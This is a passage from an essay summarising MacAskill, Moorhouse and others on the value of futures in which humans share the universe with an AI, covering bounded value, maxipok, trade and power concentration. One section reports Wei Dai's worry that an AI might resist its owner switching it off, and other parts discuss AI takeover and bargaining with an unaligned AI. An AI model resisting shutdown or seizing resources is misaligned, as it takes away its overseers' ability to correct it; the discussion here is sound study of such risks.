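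The joint method makes great futures much easier to reach, but it can also make a tiny change decisive. If a future held a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, its total value would be zero, no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future nearly as good as any could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view on which great futures are easy to reach is probably wrong.

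They may judge the intuition behind the ceiling too harshly. Someone can feel sure that common-sense utopia is wonderful without having a formula for adding up the value of galaxies. But the intuition concerns a world with almost no suffering, so it gives some support to settling for a small share beside a harmless AI and very little to settling for one beside a cruel AI.

### How much better the best uses are

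Humans could hold nearly everything and still achieve very little if the best ways to use resources are far better than the ordinary ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea "extremity of the best". They call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates bliss with the least possible energy. Their stricter definition of extremity of the best requires the best uses to be, on average, more than 1,000 times as good as the other worthwhile uses that people are likely to choose.

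Suppose the ratio is exactly 1,000, and humans with 90% of the universe devote 1% of it to the best uses and 99% to ordinary ones. They achieve

0.9 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.0099

or about 1% of the attainable value. Winning the last tenth of the universe from the AI would add only 0.1 percentage points. Devoting 2% of their existing share to the best uses instead of 1% would add 0.9. Humans with a mere tenth of the universe would achieve 10% if they used all of it in the best way, so on this view what people aim at could matter much more than how much they hold.

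Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this doesn't support the idea, because it doesn't mean that nearly all likely arrangements are worthless. MacAskill and Assadi compare that inference to predicting that General Motors will fail to build a working car because most ways of arranging metal don't produce one. The value of the best use must also have some limit, since a given amount of energy can support only so much computation.

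Some people report experiences that seem far more valuable than everything else in their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) reports a small online survey from 2019 with 97 usable responses. Respondents recalled their most intense and second most intense experiences of pleasure and of pain, and said how many times stronger the top one was. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. If each step up from the mildest feeling were that large, six or seven steps would span a hundredfold range. In simulations, the answers fitted a distribution with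 many extreme experiences better than a normal bell curve.

The survey gives the thousandfold claim only weak support. A hundredfold range from the mildest feeling to the strongest is ten times too small, and the relevant difference, between the best use and an ordinary good one, would be smaller still. People's answers were also inconsistent. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median score was 9.6 for the best pleasure and 8.5 for the second best, far from a ratio of two. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people run out of room at the top of the scale, but it is just as possible that people have no clear idea what "twice as intense" means.

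Research on perception suggests a narrower range. Brightness, loudness and weight roughly obey Weber's law: the smallest change people notice is a fixed fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of about 20 grams at one kilogram. If this means that each doubling of a stimulus adds an equal step of feeling, making the stimulus 1,000 times as strong adds only about ten steps. In *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, Berkovich and Meiran (2024) found the same pattern in emotions, but pleasant feelings fitted it only when participants were asked about positive feelings, and unpleasant ones only when they were asked about negative feelings. The participants were undergraduates without depression, and their feelings were probably much less intense than Dostoevsky's bliss.

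Both findings could be true. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that pleasure may level off within one kind of experience while differing enormously between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

They also propose that readers test themselves by choosing between two options. One is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far. The other is three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing good or bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years is betting that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. Most people would probably prefer the ten years, but nobody can properly imagine the alternative, and engineered minds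 might be capable of better experiences than human minds evolved to have.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the thousandfold claim. In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it likely that a few uses of resources would be far better than the rest, but their argument needed only a much smaller gap. If the best uses were only ten times better than ordinary ones, humans who held 90% of the universe and devoted 1% of it to the best uses and the rest to ordinary ones would achieve about 10% of the attainable value, far less than 90%.

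### Being unsure which view is right

People who can't decide between these views might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, one unbounded and two with a ceiling, and assign each a probability of one third. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the other two, so the average is about 0.53.

The average assumes that the best future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best future enormously better on a linear view but hardly any better on a bounded one. Someone who kept counting the best future as 1 on both views would have had to give everyday gains, such as a thousand extra happy lives, less than a billionth of their former weight on the linear view, just because the universe turned out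 to be bigger. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd. On the methods they consider most plausible, the best future counts for more on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones.

This makes uncertainty less comforting for people who hope to be content with a small share. Suppose someone gives equal probability to a linear view and to a view on which value is tanh(4s), where s is the share of the universe. If both views assign the same value to the best future, half of the universe is worth about 73% of that future. If the linear view assigns it 100 times as much value, half is worth about 50.5%. Philosophers don't agree on how to compare value across views, so neither figure is conclusive.

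### Why a divided future is rarely all or nothing

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which tells people to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, works best if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy". It could be true if the maximum value were low enough that almost any surviving civilisation would come close to it. It could also be true under extremity of the best, if a civilisation either produced valorium everywhere or produced almost none. Bostrom suggested that many good-enough civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

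A permanent division of the universe could give the future an intermediate value. If one group uses 30% of all resources in the best way and the others achieve almost nothing, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, even if the best use is a million times better than any other. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the longer paper, MacAskill and Assadi write that value varies continuously with the fraction of resources each group holds. Value can also vary continuously within a group, because individuals can divide their own resources between the best uses and ordinary ones. If value has a low upper limit, most of these futures could still be close to the maximum, but only if nobody uses their share to do harm.

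The argument is strongest when a few groups hold most of the universe. If three groups each hold a third, and each has an independent 10% chance of using its part in the best way, there is a 27% chance that the future is worth about a third or two thirds of the maximum. With a million small groups, nearly every future would again be one of two kinds, extinction or a future worth very close to 10% of the maximum. Even then, anyone who could make all the groups a little more likely to choose well would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. A bargain between humanity and one unaligned AI has only two parties, the fewest possible, so it is very different from the case with a million groups.

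Cotton-Barratt, in a reply collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be false, and that the fair test is how often it is good advice compared with other rules. He finds a weaker claim more plausible, that most of the lasting changes which move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of what it could have had. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. So maxipok may be good advice in general but a poor guide to negotiating shares.

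### Paying for safety with value

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P_b be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K_b the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Let P_x and K_x be the same quantities if people take action x. The action changes expected value by

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

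Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100 points, the greater safety adds 1 point and the loss of freedom and diversity subtracts 5, so the world government makes the future 4 points worse. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

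Now suppose that humans can remove the same 1% risk only by handing 5% of the universe to an AI. If value is linear and the AI is harmless, the deal still loses 4 points. If value follows tanh(4s), giving up that 5% loses only about 0.03 points, so the deal gains almost a full point. In the earlier choice between 0.80 and 0.855, the compromise gains 15 points from safety and, if value is linear, loses 9.5 from the smaller share. On the bounded curve, the smaller share loses less than 0.1 points.

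MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", not only on existential catastrophes. They define grand challenges as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If value rises in proportion to the share, negotiations over a thousandth of the reachable universe (4 million galaxies) would qualify. If value follows tanh(4s), where s is the human share, raising that share from 90% to 90.1% would add only about 0.001%, and the negotiators would do better to spend their time making sure that the AI did no harm with its part.

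## Whether humans would use their share well

The calculations favouring a partial share have mostly assumed that humans would make the best possible use of whatever they kept. If humans achieved only a tenth of the value their resources allowed, then under the proportional model a 90% share would yield 9% of the attainable value, and full control would yield 10%.

### When people have all they want for themselves

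The main reason for optimism is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. MacAskill and Assadi express the argument as a formula for what a person wants:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here U is how well the person's wants are satisfied, x is what she spends on herself, and y is what she spends on moral aims. The function f flattens as x grows, because a tenth house adds less than a first. The function g rises in a nearly straight line, because helping the millionth stranger does as much good as helping the first.

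For example, let f(x) be √x and g(y) be 0.001y, with both amounts in dollars. Another dollar spent on herself is worth 1 / (2√x), which falls to 0.001, the value of a dollar given away, when x reaches $250,000. She therefore keeps the first $250,000 and gives away the rest. With $1 million she gives away 75%, and with $1 trillion more than 99.9999%. If she cared only a tenth as much about morality, she would keep $25 million, which is still only 0.0025% of $1 trillion.

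In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make the people who decide society's future millions or even billions of times richer than today's decision-makers. Those people might then use nearly all of their resources to do good, even if they have only a weak wish to do so.

However, some selfish wants don't level off. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Wanting to be the richest person alive does level off for whoever succeeds, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that if many people want it, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Suppose the woman in the example above also values each dollar spent on making copies of herself at 0.002. She then spends all her spare money on copies, although she sincerely cares about morality half as much as she cares about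 copies.

Today's billionaires donate too little to give the optimistic argument much support. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence, since some may be saving to give more later, but they can already afford almost anything money can buy.

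People might also spend generously on the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine endless temples to a favourite god. The formula shows only that moral aims could come to dominate spending, and g rises just as steeply if those aims are mistaken.

### Whether people would agree on what is good

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold accurate views about what makes the future good and care enough to act on them, even if no disaster or early lock-in prevented them from acting. Such people would care about whatever turns out to be best, so they would drop a favourite cause if they learned it was misguided.

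People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim, so agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. One person might then want lives of undifferentiated bliss, while another wants lives full of projects and satisfied ambitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

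Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Modern values may also depend heavily on accidents, such as which countries industrialised first.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, and they might find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might instruct an AI never to question their religion or their loyalty to their own group. Others might hear the arguments but not act on them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill called this the most likely failure, since people often accept the case for vegetarianism or for giving to charity and then do nothing.

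Using their share well would be difficult for humans whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may seem so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. People might also prefer not to learn it if believing it would change what they want. If there are no such facts, what is good depends on what each person would want after reflection, and there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same answer. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

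MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the essay raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. If humans with full control would achieve 10%, losing a tenth of that control would reduce the figure by one percentage point, while learning to use the rest twice as well would then add nine.

### Assistants that respect their owners' mistakes

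People could also lose value through more practical errors, even with an obedient AI's help. Christiano's plan is for such an AI to gather flexible influence and leave its owner in charge. Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people make all kinds of mistakes in pursuing what they really want. An AI that respects its owner's short-term wishes also goes along with those mistakes, and unaligned AIs can take advantage of them. For instance, an owner might veto a plan for mining an asteroid because she can't understand it, and a rival AI with no owner to convince would get the asteroid.

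Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an instruction such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." The AI should follow the preferences its owner would have, on reflection, about the near future. For example, she wants to stay in control even if she can't tell whether she is, so the AI should keep her in control and not merely make her feel that she is.

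Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning of "short-term preferences" to argue that the AI would be safe, and a broad one to argue that it could compete. He also worried that an AI might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano answered that it may be wise, as a safeguard, to make AI systems always accept correction, even when people would on reflection prefer otherwise. That would protect the owner from the AI's errors, but it would also let her make some mistakes that the AI would otherwise have prevented.

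Christiano's reply works best for mistakes about means. Almost anyone with plans for the future would be better off owning the asteroid, so an AI can acquire it for someone without knowing what she ultimately values. Mistakes about ends are harder to fix, because the AI eventually has to ask her what to do with the asteroid. Christiano said he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to spoil it. He also acknowledged that a person's reflective self might be selfish and opposed to her present values.

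### What trade between value systems could achieve

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, comes to hold the right aims and acts on them. Such a minority could achieve results far out of proportion to its size by trading with people who want different things.

Suppose humans hold 3.6 billion of the 4 billion reachable galaxies, including the Milky Way. A majority with common-sense values owns 90% of each of these galaxies, and a group of total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, owns the other 10%. The majority cares mostly about what happens nearby, so it places 99% of the human share's value in the Milky Way. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally. Each group thinks the other's projects are worth nothing.

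The utilitarians offer to trade their tenth of the Milky Way for everything the majority owns elsewhere. The table compares what each group gets with what it could achieve if it owned the whole human share.

| Group | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense majority | 90% | 99% |
| Total utilitarians | 10% | More than 99.9999999% |

Both groups gain, and neither has to persuade the other. If the utilitarians are right about what matters, the trade raises the value of the future from 9% to almost 90% of what is attainable, even though an AI keeps its tenth.

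Groups could also trade because one is more patient or more willing to take risks than another. Sometimes they could share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

Trade helps much less when every group wants as many galaxies as it can get. Suppose two kinds of utilitarian each own half of the universe but disagree about which experiences are best. A compromise helps both only if there is some kind of life that each group considers more than half as good as its own favorite. MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't, because he expects the best experiences to be far better than the nearest alternatives.

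Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with their resources as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would start with 0.1% of the distant galaxies and hold only about 1% after everyone with more modest wants had sold theirs, and altruists disagree among themselves.

The minority also needs permission to use what it buys. A majority might ban an activity it sees no point in, without realising that it has banned most of what the minority values.

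Threats could undo these gains, for the same reasons that a reckless minority can extort a majority. If one person cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first pays. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion is his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade. If 2% of human resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did ten times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the value of an otherwise perfectly used human share would fall from 100% to 78%. People with the right aims may also be less willing to make threats, so they may lose resources even if nobody carries one out.

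### Who holds the human share

The proportional model gives the same score to a 99% human share whether one ruler holds it or 8 billion people do. If value is linear in resources, nobody trades, and the ruler is picked at random, the expected value is the same in both cases. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance of using resources in the best way. The ruler would then have a one in 10,000 chance of creating a superb future, while 8 billion equal owners would almost certainly devote about a ten-thousandth of their resources to the best uses.

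Dictators aren't chosen at random, though, and MacAskill, who mentions Stalin, Hitler and Mao, thinks the people who become dictators are often much worse than average. A ruler without equals also has nobody to challenge his ideas. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that rule by one person or a small group could plausibly be worse than rule by AI, because humans fall far short of their own moral standards and he expects future AI systems to meet them better than a randomly chosen person would. If he is right, humans could be worse off with 99% of the influence held by one person or a small group than if they had lost all of it.

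A ruler who owns everything also has nobody to trade with. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models trade among three kinds of powerful people. "Bodhisattvas" have the right aims and want to spread flourishing as widely as possible, "rivals" want just as many resources for an incompatible goal, and "easygoers" are content with what is nearby. The easygoers sell the distant galaxies to the other two groups, who divide them.

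Let one person in 10,000 be a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 a rival. If N people hold power, the expected fraction of value is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival. On average, bodhisattvas get half of what the two groups divide. The expected result is 0.01% of the value of the human share with a single ruler, 1% with 100 people, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million, after which adding more people makes almost no difference.

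These results depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. A larger group is also more likely to include someone willing and able to destroy everything. Weighing such effects, Forethought suggests that between 10,000 and a million powerful people would be best, provided they differ as much as randomly chosen humans do. This range leaves out fairness, which would favour spreading power more widely.

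Spreading power could help even if nearly everyone wanted endless resources for private projects. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor imagine people who spend money on ordinary comforts, simulated copies of themselves, and a shared good that everyone values a little, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on her own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. The table shows how these people would divide $100 trillion.

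| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If they all agree to contribute, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good. She values that spending twice as much as a dollar spent on copies.

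The agreement is hard to keep because each person would do best if everyone else paid. Davidson and his co-authors doubt that voluntary contracts can solve this, since people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid paying for it. They favour governments that can tax people to fund what voters choose. The result also depends on whether people give more when their giving does more good. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income regardless, and if that continued, acting together would change nothing.

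Without cooperation, spreading power among more people can reduce moral spending. Suppose people had no use for copies and each wanted only $400 worth of comforts. A single ruler would spend everything beyond that $400 on the shared good, while 10 billion people acting separately would first spend $4 trillion on their own comforts. The effect of who holds the human share therefore depends largely on whether they can make and enforce agreements.

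### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that people aim for a society that can find its way to a very good future, without first deciding what that future is. He calls such a society "viatopia", from the Latin for "by way of". In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but can climb to higher ground and look around.

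MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. Someone taking the second approach might rush to build superintelligence because it could cure diseases, and give too little weight to the danger of a permanent dictatorship. A viatopia would have abundant resources, little risk of catastrophe, and institutions that help people reflect, trade and be persuaded by better arguments. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the idea was slightly vacuous. MacAskill agreed that it is mainly a framework, but said it has consequences, such as counting against concentrating power in a few hands, which some people favour as a way to reduce existential risk.

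MacAskill doesn't say what share of influence humans must keep, but his definition of viatopia limits it. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, judged from today. If that outcome is close to 100% of attainable value, value is linear in resources, and the AI's part is worth nothing, then a society where humans keep less than half of the universe can't qualify. One where they keep 90% qualifies only if they can expect to achieve at least 56% of the value their resources allow, far above MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the future as a whole. If value instead follows the bounded curve tanh(4s), where s is the human share, a 14% share would be enough, provided humans used it perfectly.

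Humans also have to avoid committing their resources too early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests delaying claims on space and making major new laws expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This arrangement helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

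Humans could make the rules for their own share of influence temporary. If an AI's share were growing, though, the division between its share and theirs would have to be an exception, because humans would do better to settle it early.

One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that a society should stay open to revision forever. Humans could keep revising their laws and moral views, but resources benefit nobody until someone uses them, and energy used for one kind of life is no longer available for another. Humans could still settle a few galaxies first and learn from the results before committing the rest.
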